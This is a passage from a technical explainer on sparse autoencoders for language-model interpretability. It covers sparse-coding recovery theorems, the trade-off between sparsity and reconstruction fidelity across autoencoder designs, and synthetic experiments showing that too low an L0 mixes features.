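| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |

A penalty on L0 would not shrink the readings. If each active latent adds a fixed penalty β to the loss, then keeping a latent at its full reading adds β and setting it to zero adds aⱼ². The best rule therefore leaves a reading unchanged if its square is above β and sets it to zero otherwise. Shrinkage is a side effect of replacing L0 with L1, and several newer sparse autoencoder designs avoid it.

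The ReLU encoder has nearly the same form as soft thresholding. If the directions are perpendicular, the codes are non-negative and every latent has an offset of −α/2, then ReLU(Mx + b) is exactly the best code. If the directions overlap, one pass is not enough, because each reading includes interference from the other active latents. Iterated shrinkage deals with this by repeatedly computing the remaining error, adding that error's readings to the current code, and applying the soft threshold.

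### When the sparsest code is unique

L1 would be a poor substitute if it usually led to a different code from L0. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, gave a condition under which the two agree. It depends on the mutual coherence μ, which is the largest overlap between any two directions in the dictionary. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical or opposite ones. If a code for x satisfies

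L0(c) < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then it is the only code that sparse, and minimising L1 finds it. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers codes with up to five active directions.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that two different codes give the same x, and let e be their difference, with k non-zero entries. Then e₁d₁ + … + eₙdₙ = 0. Let eⱼ be the entry with the largest absolute value. The other k − 1 non-zero terms must cancel eⱼdⱼ, but each of their directions overlaps with dⱼ by at most μ and has a weight of magnitude at most |eⱼ|. This is possible only if μ(k − 1) is at least 1, so k is at least 1 + 1/μ. Every non-zero entry of e is non-zero in at least one of the two codes, so their L0 values add up to at least 1 + 1/μ. With μ = 0.1, the sum is at least 11, so if one code has five active directions, any other code for the same x has at least six.

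A similar calculation shows why minimizing L1 finds this code. In any such e, a single entry can hold at most μ/(1 + μ) of the total L1. For μ = 0.1 this is 9.1%, so five entries hold at most 45.5%. Moving from the sparse code to a rival can therefore reduce the L1 of the five active entries by at most 45.5% of the L1 of e, but it adds at least 54.5% in entries that were zero, so every rival has a higher L1. With six active entries, the possible reduction rises to 54.5% and the minimum addition falls to 45.5%, so the calculation no longer guarantees that the sparse code has the lowest L1.

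*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a single condition under which both the greedy method orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimization are guaranteed to find the sparsest code.

An autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, so it also matters what happens when x contains some error. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that sparse codes are unstable in general, meaning that a tiny change in x can produce a very different code. They show that the problem is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is suitable. Bruckstein and colleagues give the formula. If the true code has k active entries and the permitted reconstruction error has length δ, then the squared distance between the true code and the sparsest code within that error is at most

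4δ² / (1 − μ(2k − 1))

When μ = 0.1, the code can be off by up to 2.8δ with three active entries and up to 6.3δ with five, so codes with fewer active entries are more reliable.

### Why the guarantee is so much stricter than practice

The guarantee falls far short of the L0 values of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues describe as typical. Consider a dictionary of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, slightly wider than the largest autoencoders in their benchmark. The overlap between two random directions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√2,304, or 0.021. The dictionary contains 2.7 billion pairs, and the largest of that many values from a normal distribution should lie about 6.3 standard deviations from zero. That makes μ about 0.13, and

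½(1 + 1/0.13) ≈ 4.3

so the guarantee covers codes with at most four active latents. Arranging the directions more carefully would help only a little. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit on μ for any dictionary of a given size, which here is 0.0205, and even that would cover only 24 active latents.

The guarantee may be weaker for trained dictionaries than for random ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which the dictionaries often contained pairs of nearly opposite directions, because most sparse autoencoders don't allow negative activity. One such pair pushes μ close to 1, and the guarantee then covers at most one active latent.

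Worst-case guarantees are pessimistic because they must hold for every possible set of active latents. Suppose 100 latents in the random dictionary are active at strength 1. In the worst case, they all overlap with the same inactive direction by 0.13 and with the same sign, which gives that direction a reading of 13. Normally the overlaps are much smaller, around 0.021, and have mixed signs, so most of them cancel. The typical interference is then about √100 × 0.021, or 0.21.

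Bruckstein and colleagues tried to recover random sparse codes over 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, testing 100 codes for each value of L0. The coherence of the directions was 0.424, which guarantees success only for codes with one active entry. But both L1 and greedy search succeeded up to an L0 of 26.

For large random dictionaries, the change from success to failure is sharp. When n is much larger than m, L1 almost always finds the sparsest code if its L0 is below about

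m / (2 ln(n/m))

and almost always fails above it. For the dictionary of 73,728 directions this gives about 330. The formula is only exact in the limit of very large dictionaries, but 330 is comfortably above the values that researchers use.

| 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions | Largest L0 covered |
|---|---|
| Coherence guarantee, random directions | 4 |
| Coherence guarantee, lowest possible μ | 24 |
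| L1 usually succeeds, random directions | about 330 |
| Sparsest code is unique, random directions | 1,152 |

The last row holds because any 2,304 random directions are linearly independent, so at least 2,305 are needed for a sum with nonzero weights to equal zero. Two different codes for the same x must therefore have at least 2,305 active entries between them, so if one has 1,152 or fewer, no other code for x is as sparse. Between 330 and 1,152 active entries, the sparsest code is unique, but minimising L1 usually misses it.

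A more flexible condition than coherence is the restricted isometry property, which looks at small groups of directions instead of pairs. It requires that, for every code with at most k active entries, the squared length of the reconstruction is close to the squared length of the code:

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

Here D is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions, and δ is now a small tolerance. The condition means any k directions are almost perpendicular as a group. Random dictionaries meet it with high probability at much higher L0 values than coherence allows. However, checking it for a particular trained dictionary would mean testing every group of k directions.

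### When the dictionary is also unknown

All these results assume that the dictionary is known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn it, which makes the problem non-convex even with an L1 penalty. Swapping two directions, along with their entries in every code, gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions is generally bad. The loss therefore has many separate minima, and a theorem can at best guarantee the right dictionary up to the order and signs of its directions.

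Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of L1. They assumed that each entry of a code is non-zero with probability p, independently of the others, and that the non-zero entries are drawn from a normal distribution. Their main result covers only a basis, which has as many directions as dimensions. Every vector then has one code, and the only question left is which basis is correct, much as in the earlier example of French and legal text.

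The answer depends on μ₂, a measure of how much one direction overlaps with all the others together: square its overlaps, add them up, take the square root, and use the largest result in the dictionary. With enough samples, the true basis is very likely to be a local minimum if

μ₂ < 1 − p

For example, if 1,000 directions all overlap by 0.01, μ₂ is about 0.32 and up to 68% of the entries can be non-zero, so the codes hardly have to be sparse. The number of samples needed grows only a little faster than the number of directions.

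A guarantee of a local minimum is weak, because training finds that minimum only from a good enough starting point. Gribonval and Schnass saw no false minima in experiments with two directions in two dimensions, but they had no proof for larger cases. They also left open what happens with noisy data or with more directions than dimensions, and sparse autoencoders have both.

Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum. For a basis with coherence μ, the condition can hold with on the order of 1/μ² active entries, compared with 1/μ in Donoho and Elad's guarantee. At μ = 0.1, these are 100 and 10, before constant factors. The larger figure is an average over random codes and doesn't hold for every code. The result also applies only to a basis, not to the wide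 dictionaries of sparse autoencoders.

### Recent theory on sparse autoencoders

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) cover dictionaries with more features than dimensions. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of features with non-negative weights. Under further conditions, they prove that their training method recovers all the features, and they believe this is the first such proof for a sparse autoencoder. Instead of using an L1 penalty, the method adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent fires, but not too often. The proof therefore doesn't apply to autoencoders trained in the usual ways. They also developed an improved variant for real language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Because the true features of these models are unknown, they could only measure reconstruction, sparsity and agreement between training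 runs.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reaches a more negative conclusion from different assumptions. It assumes the geometry of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and derives a formula for the autoencoder's solution. Up to reordering and added zeros, the encoder is the transpose of the matrix that put the features into superposition. This encoder shrinks features that share dimensions or loses them entirely. In one example, the strongest true feature has a value of 1.0, but the strongest latent has a value of 0.5 and belongs to a different feature, so anyone who read only the top latent would misinterpret the input. Interference between features causes this loss, so removing the L1 penalty would not prevent it.

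Nelson and colleagues use a weaker standard, calling an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, end up with nearly the same dictionary and codes. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that is equally accurate and meets the same L0 limit but activates different latents on some inputs.

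A small example shows how this can happen. Take the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let x = (0.6, 1.8). Then

x = 0.6d₁ + 1.8d₂ = d₂ + d₃

Both codes reconstruct the input exactly and have an L0 of 2. A TopK autoencoder that keeps two latents would have the same reconstruction loss with either, so two training runs could learn the same dictionary and still encode this input differently. An L1 penalty would favour d₂ + d₃, which has an L1 of 2 instead of 2.4, but a lower L1 doesn't make it the correct description.

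To rule out such cases, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property, requiring it only for the groups of latents that are active in pairs of observed codes, which researchers can measure in a trained autoencoder. They also assume that the active latents vary enough between inputs and, in particular, that no two latents always occur together. This excludes data like the earlier example, where every text was a French contract. Under these conditions the codes are nearly identifiable, and Nelson and colleagues report that their trained dictionaries approximately satisfy the relaxed property.

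They also doubt that the usual encoder, a single linear step followed by a threshold, can find the sparsest codes. A rough calculation for the random dictionary of 73,728 directions supports this doubt. With 100 latents active at strength 1 and typical interference of 0.21, a threshold of 0.5 would let in about 600 inactive latents. A threshold high enough to keep out nearly all of these would lose about a quarter of the active ones. L1 minimisation should still find the right code, since 100 is well below 330. A trained encoder can adjust its weights and offsets to the data and may do better, but the theorems about L1 minimisation do not automatically apply to it.

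Nelson and colleagues allow latents to be negative, which removes the need for pairs of opposite latents and brings the autoencoder closer to the classical theory. Chen and colleagues assume latents are non-negative, arguing that the opposite of a feature would often be an unrelated or contradictory concept. Experiments are needed to determine which assumption suits language models better.

### From the theorems to language models

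Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet the conditions of any of these theorems. The codes might not be sparse enough. The theorems that allow more nonzero entries also assume random directions and independent entries, but related features may have similar directions and tend to occur in the same texts.

When the conditions fail, the sparsest code can be wrong. In the toy network with two features in one dimension, values of 0.8 and 0.6 gave x = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The sparsest code for 0.2 is (0.2, 0), which reconstructs x perfectly and has a lower L0 and L1 than the true code, (0.8, 0.6), so even a perfect algorithm would return the wrong code. Similarly, when the dictionary has to be learned, setting L0 below the true number of active features can favour wrong directions.

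Researchers can test some of the conditions by measuring a trained dictionary's coherence, its reconstruction error and the agreement between training runs. But nobody can test recovery itself, as Nelson and colleagues point out, because the true features are unknown. Agreement between runs is necessary for recovery but not sufficient, because two runs can learn the same wrong features.

The theorems also don't show whether a recovered feature is interpretable. In the proofs, a direction is only a list of numbers, so they would hold equally well for a direction that stands for French text and for one that stands for a jumble of tokens nobody could describe. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat recovering a feature and being able to interpret it as separate outcomes that need separate evidence.

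## How much accuracy is lost as the code gets sparser

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activation vectors at a given L0. Lowering L0 almost always makes the reconstruction worse. How much worse depends on the autoencoder's design, the width of its dictionary and the measure of accuracy.

### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. It depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers often divide it by the error they would get from always guessing the average activation vector, x̄:

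fraction of variance unexplained = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always predicting the average. Explained variance is one minus this fraction.

Squared error treats a mistake in any direction alike, but the language model may depend on some directions much more than others. A second kind of measure therefore puts x̂ back into the model in place of x, lets the later layers run as usual, and checks how much the predictions suffer. The usual yardstick for predictions is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, convert it into a percentage called loss recovered:

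loss recovered = 1 − (CE_rebuilt − CE_clean) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE_clean is the cross-entropy of the unmodified model, CE_rebuilt is the cross-entropy when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation vector, and CE_zero is the cross-entropy when zeros replace it. A perfect autoencoder scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Two of their autoencoders for Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google, show how misleading the percentage can be. One rebuilds the residual stream at layer 20, and the other rebuilds the output that the layer 13 MLP, a block of neurons, adds to the residual stream.

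| | Residual stream, layer 20 | MLP output, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| CE_clean | 2.5426 | 2.5426 |
| CE_rebuilt | 3.0281 | 2.5601 |
| CE_zero | 19.5891 | 2.5878 |
| Added loss (CE_rebuilt − CE_clean) | 0.4855 | 0.0175 |
| Loss recovered | 97% | 61% |

The autoencoder with the better percentage adds about 28 times as much loss. Its added loss of 0.4855 corresponds to a 38% fall in the probability of the correct token (as a geometric average), while the other's 0.0175 corresponds to a fall of less than 2%. It still gets the better percentage because the score measures added loss relative to the loss from wiping the component, which is very large for the residual stream and small for that one MLP. The score can exceed 100%. For one attention output at layer 27, an autoencoder with an L0 of 0.0 scored 121%, because the model predicted the text used better with the average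 output than with the real one.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggest a more informative measure, the training compute needed to produce a language model with the same loss. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions substituted in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss recovered is therefore best used to compare autoencoders at the same place in the same model, and added loss is easier to interpret on its own.

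### Drawing and reading the curve

A curve of accuracy against L0 needs several autoencoders with the same design, width and training data. The experimenter trains each with a different sparsity setting, measures its mean L0 and its accuracy on held-out text, and plots one point per autoencoder. These are Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results at layer 20 of Gemma-7B for their Gated design, with 131,072 latents, and for one standard autoencoder with a ReLU and an L1 penalty:

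| Design | L0 | Added loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 123.4 | 0.071 | 99.58% |
| Gated | 67.3 | 0.119 | 99.30% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 0.251 | 98.53% |
| Gated | 12.3 | 0.487 | 97.14% |
| Gated | 8.2 | 0.657 | 96.15% |
| ReLU with L1 | 27.8 | 0.486 | 97.15% |

In the Gated rows, each halving of L0 multiplies the added loss by roughly 1.7 or 1.8, with no sudden jumps. Codes of 12 latents have about seven times the added loss of codes of 123.

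Designs can be compared at equal sparsity or at equal accuracy. At an L0 of about 28, the Gated autoencoder adds half as much loss as the standard one. At equal accuracy, it needs 12 active latents, while the standard one needs 28. A design that loses less accuracy at every L0 is called a Pareto improvement.

Individual points can be unreliable because training sometimes goes wrong. At the same layer, one standard autoencoder had an L0 of 46 and recovered 97.95% of the loss, while another had an L0 of 49 and recovered 95.26%. Over 91% of the second autoencoder's latents were dead, so its dictionary was effectively much smaller. Researchers usually draw the curve through the best runs, which is reasonable if each design gets a similar number of attempts.

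### Five ways to set sparsity

The main designs differ in how the encoder selects the active latents. Let zⱼ be the encoder's output for latent j before any cut-off.

| Design | Activity of latent j | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | zⱼ if positive, otherwise 0 | α times the L1 of the code, added to the loss |
| Gated | zⱼ if positive and a separate gate reading gⱼ is also positive, otherwise 0 | α times the sum of the positive gate readings, added to the loss |
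| JumpReLU | zⱼ if above a learned threshold θⱼ, otherwise 0 | λ times the L0 of the code, added to the loss |
| TopK | zⱼ if among the k largest for this token, otherwise 0 | k |
| BatchTopK | zⱼ if among the Nk largest in a batch of N tokens, otherwise 0 | k |

**ReLU with L1** was the standard design until 2024. Its best-known fault is shrinkage. In the run above with an L0 of 27.8, the reconstructions were about 12% too small, and in a sparser run with an L0 of 10.4 they were about 23% too small.

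The ReLU causes a related problem because one number determines both whether a latent is active and how active it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented feature. When the feature is absent, interference from other features makes its reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the reading varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that cuts off at 0 preserves the size of positive readings but fires on half of the inputs where the feature is absent. Lowering the offset so that it cuts off at 1 reduces this to 16%, but a reading of 2 then comes out as 1. Doubling the output would restore the 2, but it would also turn a reading of 1.5 into 1 and a reading of 2.5 into 3.

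**Gated** autoencoders determine whether a latent is active separately from how large its activation is. A gate determines the first, and a second calculation sets the size. Both use the same direction for each latent, with different scales and offsets, so the design adds few parameters. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not shrink the sizes. The gate uses a step function, which gives no useful gradient for training, so the loss has an extra term that penalizes errors in a reconstruction made from the gate's positive values before the step. This second reconstruction adds up to 50% more compute to each training step, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues compensated by giving the standard autoencoders 50% more latents.

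The Gated design still did better than the standard autoencoder at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and in Gemma-7B at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites. At many sites it needed half the L0 for the same loss recovered. Its reconstructions were also almost exactly the right size, but fixing shrinkage explains only a small part of the gain. Freezing a standard autoencoder's directions and correcting only the sizes of its latents left most of the gap, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also led training to worse directions.

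**JumpReLU** is a ReLU that jumps from zero to its full value at a threshold, which is mathematically the same as a Gated encoder with shared directions. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train this threshold directly with a penalty on L0, so they need neither the L1 term nor the second reconstruction.

The difficulty is that L0, being a count, gives no useful gradient on a single token. Over many tokens, however, the average L0 changes smoothly as the threshold moves, because some readings always lie close to it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tokens have readings within a window of width 0.1 around θⱼ. Raising θⱼ by 0.01 should then switch the latent off on about 2 of the 1,000 tokens and lower mean L0 by 0.002, a slope of −0.2. The training method, called a straight-through estimator, uses this kind of estimate in place of the true gradient:

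slope of mean L0 ≈ −(share of readings within ε/2 of θⱼ) / ε

A similar estimate gives the effect on the reconstruction error. A narrow window contains few readings, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one includes readings too far from the threshold. They used ε = 0.001 on activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

For perpendicular directions, training settles at θⱼ² = λ, the cut-off derived earlier for an L0 penalty.

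"Jumping Ahead" tested JumpReLU sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents at each of nine sites. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructions were consistently more faithful than Gated ones and at least as faithful as TopK ones, often slightly more so. But JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but each one appears in a large share of the codes a person might read.

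**TopK** lets the experimenter set L0 directly. With all three penalties, the experimenter chooses α or λ instead, so reaching an L0 of 50 takes trial and error. Gao and colleagues, who published a month before the JumpReLU paper, fix L0 by choosing k, so their main loss is just the squared error. An extra term trains dead latents to predict what the live ones missed. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures, compared with only 7% in the 16-million-latent autoencoder trained with them.

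On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK had a clearly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than ReLU with L1, and was comparable to Gated. The advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. One test for shrinkage kept the same latents active in each code but adjusted their values to minimise the squared error. The ReLU values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but the TopK values did not. As with the Gated design, correcting the ReLU values closed only part of the gap to TopK.

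TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a full stop or the key word in a complicated sentence. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal". Their autoencoders also adapted to the k used in training, so allowing many more latents afterwards made reconstructions worse.

**BatchTopK** relaxes this limit by applying it to a training batch as a whole instead of to each token (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*). After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise a token's code would depend on which other tokens were in its batch. The number of latents used per token ranged from one to more than 80. The tokens with the fewest latents were mainly start-of-text markers, which carry little information.

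At k = 16, 32 and 64, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower squared error and lower added loss than JumpReLU. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every k tested but lower added loss only at k = 16, so a reconstruction with lower squared error can still be worse for the model's predictions.

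Easier control of L0 is a smaller advantage than it appears, because the JumpReLU paper also describes a version whose penalty grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target. Autoencoders trained with this penalty ended up close to their targets, and their curve of accuracy against L0 was similar.

### Where the comparisons stand

In those 2024 results, the largest and most consistent gain came from removing the L1 penalty on the sizes of the latents. The differences among the newer designs are smaller and vary with the model and the measure. Each paper's own design also ranked at or near the top of that paper's comparisons, possibly because it was tuned more carefully, so small differences between designs deserve some scepticism.

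BatchTopK is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies latents that remain active over different lengths of text, uses it for every autoencoder, again with a fixed threshold after training. This is evidence that BatchTopK is convenient and performs acceptably, but not that it outperforms JumpReLU. The 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues shifted attention away from these curves. They found that gains in accuracy at a given L0 do not reliably carry over to practical tasks, so small differences between designs matter less.

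### What a wider dictionary buys

More latents can make up for a lower L0. With a larger set of directions to choose from, a few well-chosen ones can rebuild an activation vector that would otherwise need many. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their TopK autoencoders for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents and the error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

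The first part falls as the dictionary gets wider. The second part depends only on k, so no amount of width removes it. Putting numbers into the formula gives approximately:

| Latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A dictionary of a million latents with k = 32 is more accurate than one of 32,768 latents with k = 128. But wider dictionaries need more training tokens to converge. For GPT-4, the number grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number.

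Gao and colleagues were initially unsure why any error would remain at unlimited width. They suggest that activations may contain another kind of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, which a sparse sum of directions captures very slowly as width increases. The bottom row of the table is an extrapolation, so the exact size of the remaining error is uncertain.

### The error that remains

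Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error left by published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded about 247,000 activation vectors x and measured how well a linear function of x could predict the error x − x̂. They fitted the functions on 150,000 of the vectors and tested them on the rest.

If the dictionary lacks a feature, a linear function of x should predict the error. For example, if no latent stands for French text, the error on a French menu will contain the French direction, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A linear function can compute that strength from x and output the missing piece. No function could predict the error if it were random noise unrelated to x.

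The errors turned out to be surprisingly predictable:

- A linear function explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. It can therefore tell which tokens an autoencoder will reconstruct badly.
- A linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself. The share was lower for wider dictionaries, as it should be if they have fewer missing features. A separate check ruled out the possibility that the function was mostly undoing shrinkage.
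- Large autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same tokens as small ones.

The part of the error that no linear function of x predicts is more troubling. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary got wider at a fixed L0, but fell as L0 rose. If the pattern continues, wider dictionaries will recover missing features but leave some error that only a denser code or a different method can reduce. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula, which includes a term that depends only on k.

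Engels and colleagues also trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less accurately, and its latents were less interpretable, so that part probably contains fewer ordinary features. It still affects the model's predictions, because each part added to the cross-entropy in proportion to its size. An explanation based only on latents therefore leaves out activity that the model uses.

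Some of the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. To separate the two, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in the Gated paper, kept the trained dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower greedy search for the best few directions. When the search could use only 10 latents, dictionaries from autoencoders trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better results than those trained at about 10. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes better to train a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and cut its codes down afterwards than to train it with a strong penalty. The best L0 for learning directions may therefore be higher than the best L0 for reading codes, and a curve that uses one L0 for both will exaggerate how much accuracy a short code loses. However, Engels and colleagues found that a search of this kind reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, and that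 predicting part of the error from the output of autoencoders at earlier layers helped more.

### Description length as a way to choose L0

The curves show how much fidelity is lost at each level of sparsity, but not which level is best. None of the fidelity measures depends on whether people can interpret the latents. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, did not test interpretability and only expected it to match that of TopK because the designs are similar. A better curve also does not guarantee better directions, since at a low L0 a wrong dictionary can reconstruct more accurately than the true one.

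Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing L0 by the length of the explanation. Imagine sending someone the code for each token so that they can rebuild the activation vector. For every active latent, the message must give its number in the dictionary and its value. With n latents and b bits for each value, the length is at most about

L0 × (log₂ n + b) bits

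One proposal is to fix an acceptable error and choose the autoencoder that meets it with the shortest description. Identifying one of 32,768 latents takes 15 bits. If its value takes another 8, a code with an L0 of 50 takes 50 × 23 = 1,150 bits. Using a wider dictionary to make the code sparser shortens the description only if having fewer active latents saves more bits than the longer indices add. With 1,048,576 latents, each active one takes 28 bits, so L0 must fall to 41 or lower to keep the total within 1,150 bits.

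In the paper's GPT-2 example, an autoencoder with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 entries of the activation vector at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison is a little unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because the autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance while the full vector loses nothing.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1. The paper gives a description length of 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but its formula gives about 2,006. The corrected figure is still above the ordinary autoencoder's 1,405 bits, so the paper's conclusion that the ordinary autoencoder has a shorter description length than either extreme still holds.

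They tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. Those with high L0 and few latents learned small, point-like fragments. Those with low L0 and many latents learned something close to whole digits from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. In this example, the sparsest code was not the most useful, because a latent for one whole digit does not show what different digits have in common.

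Minimizing description length can also discourage needless splitting of latents. Suppose French text and legal text each occur in 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another reconstructs the activations just as well with three latents, for "French only", "legal only" and "French and legal". If the firing rates and sizes are known and each latent is either on or off, the average number of bits needed to encode a latent is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is its firing rate.

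| How often both occur | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Using three latents lowers L0 in both rows, so splitting would always look better on an accuracy–sparsity curve. Splitting reduces description length only when the two properties usually occur together, which is when a separate latent for French contracts seems most natural.

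Using this method to choose L0 requires first setting an acceptable error, and a stricter choice generally leads to a higher L0. The method also may not limit sparsity much in large language models. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, an autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents would need only about 10 active latents to match the accuracy of one with 32,768 latents at k = 50, if the formula holds at such a low k. The description would shrink from 1,150 bits to 280. Because doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent, the shortest description could come from the very wide, very sparse autoencoders that the method was meant to avoid.

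The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by assuming a very large dataset. A million directions with 768 entries of 8 bits each take about 6.1 billion bits. That adds about 6.1 bits per token if the dataset has a billion tokens, but about 6,100 if it has a million. Someone who wants to understand a limited set of texts might therefore be better off with a smaller dictionary and a higher L0.

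Finally, bits measure how long a message is, not how hard it is to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues separately require that a reader can understand each latent independently of the others, but the formula cannot measure this.

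## Experiments in which the true features are known

Researchers can measure reconstruction error and description length in any network, but neither shows whether the latents match the network's own features. An experimenter who invents the features can check this directly. Most such experiments have four steps:

1. Choose a set of feature directions, how often each feature is active, how strong it is, and which features tend to occur together.
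2. Generate millions of activation vectors, each a weighted sum of the features that happen to be active.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors without telling it the features.
4. Compare the directions in its dictionary with the true ones.

Experimenters usually compare a latent's direction with a true feature's by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. If the features are perpendicular, a latent with a similarity of 1 to one of them has recovered it, while a latent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two of them is a mixture of the two. Experimenters also know the true L0, the average number of features active per input, and can set the autoencoder's L0 above or below it.

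### What happens when L0 is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the common assumption that L0 can be chosen freely and that a lower value does no harm beyond some loss of accuracy. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which allow a fractional average L0.

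With L0 set to 2, the dictionary matched the features exactly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a component of feature 0, but no component of one another. This autoencoder had started from the correct dictionary, so training had moved it away from the solution. When feature 0 instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents gained a negative component of it. When the features were uncorrelated, there was no mixing. The mixing got worse as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

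The negative components are especially worrying in language models because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter.

An example from their proof shows why training favours mixing. Suppose 40% of inputs are French but not legal, 40% are both French and legal, and 20% are neither. Each feature has a strength of 1, and the autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per input.

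| Directions of the two latents | Error on French only | Error on French and legal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French; legal | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| French tilted towards legal; legal | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| French; French and legal combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary, in the first row, has the largest error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare it with the dictionary in the second row, but the one in the third row has an even smaller error, and it has no latent for legal text.

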